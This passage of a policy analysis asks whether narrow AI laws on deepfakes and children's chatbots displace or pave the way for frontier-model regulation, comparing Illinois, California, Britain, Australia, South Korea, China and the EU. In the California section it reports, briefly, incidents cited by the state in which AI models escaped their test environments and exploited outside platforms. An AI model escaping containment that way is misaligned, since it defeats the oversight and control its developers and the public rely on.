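Mythos may also have helped in Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the frontier bill in the House, alluded to it when he argued that the dangers were not theoretical, but he also mentioned a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a water utility. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, too late to affect the law. The legislature passed the bill in May, with a unanimous vote in the House, and the governor signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring.

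It could have affected what California did next. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures would be much stricter than SB 53, but they are only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. The announcement cites dozens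 of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It mentions the state's laws on children and chatbots only as examples of California's leadership.

The timing is evidence against a strong version of the claim that narrow laws replace frontier regulation. Newsom signed Adam's Law, California's strictest chatbot law to that point, about a week before the order. If that law had satisfied his interest in regulating AI, he probably would not have moved on to frontier models so soon. However, narrow laws might still reduce pressure for frontier regulation in a year without a shock as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

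There is also some evidence that narrow laws lead to frontier laws. Newsom's order told agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405's author had earlier tried to require audits of children's chatbots, so work on child safety may have helped produce a tool that California now wants for frontier models.

California and New York acted in 2025, before Mythos and the attack, so neither event can explain their laws. Newsom's expert report and New York's decision to follow California are better explanations.

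### Britain, Australia, South Korea and China

Countries differ even more than states do, so comparing them can rule out simple rules but can't measure an effect.

| Place | Narrow law | Rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sexual deepfakes and online safety, 2023 | Promised in 2024; no bill by late 2026 |
| Australia | Sexual deepfakes, 2024; chatbot codes, 2026 | Proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025 |
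| South Korea | Sexual deepfakes, 2020 and 2024 | AI Basic Act, passed in 2024 |
| China | Deepfakes and other synthetic content, 2023 | Mostly guidance |
| European Union | Ban on AI-generated sexual images, 2026 | AI Act, 2024 |

Britain's record fits the substitution view. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. In July 2024 a new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill to impose them. After people used Grok to make sexual images of real people, the government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. But it also wanted AI investment and good relations with the Trump administration, which could explain the delay even if the Online Safety Act played no part.

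Australia came closer to general rules but then dropped the proposal. In August 2024, its parliament passed a law against sharing sexual deepfakes. The next month, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would also have covered general-purpose models. In September 2025, it promised to restrict "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images. Three months later, its National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails in favor of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The dates fit the claim that narrow laws replace broader ones, but economic concerns explain the decision at least as well. The government's Productivity Commission had recommended pausing the guardrails because they could hold back growth.

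The chatbot rules in both countries also don't extend easily to frontier risks. Olunrewaju observes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that Australia, Britain, California and New York generally protect users by regulating particular categories of generated content. Such rules include little about how a developer should test or secure a model.

South Korea is the best national example for the stepping-stone claim. In September 2024, after sexual deepfakes of students and teachers had spread through Telegram groups, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material. In December it passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. However, Korean legislators had been proposing general AI bills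 since 2020, and the Act merged 19 of them. Three months was too short for the deepfake law to build much expertise or a new coalition, though the scandal may have made legislators more eager to pass the Act.

China reused its algorithm registry from one content rule to the next, but this reuse has not yet led to a binding law on catastrophic risk. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is nonbinding guidance.

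The European Union passed its laws in the opposite order. It already had a broad Act that covered the most capable models, and in 2026 it built on that Act by adding a ban on AI-generated sexual images.
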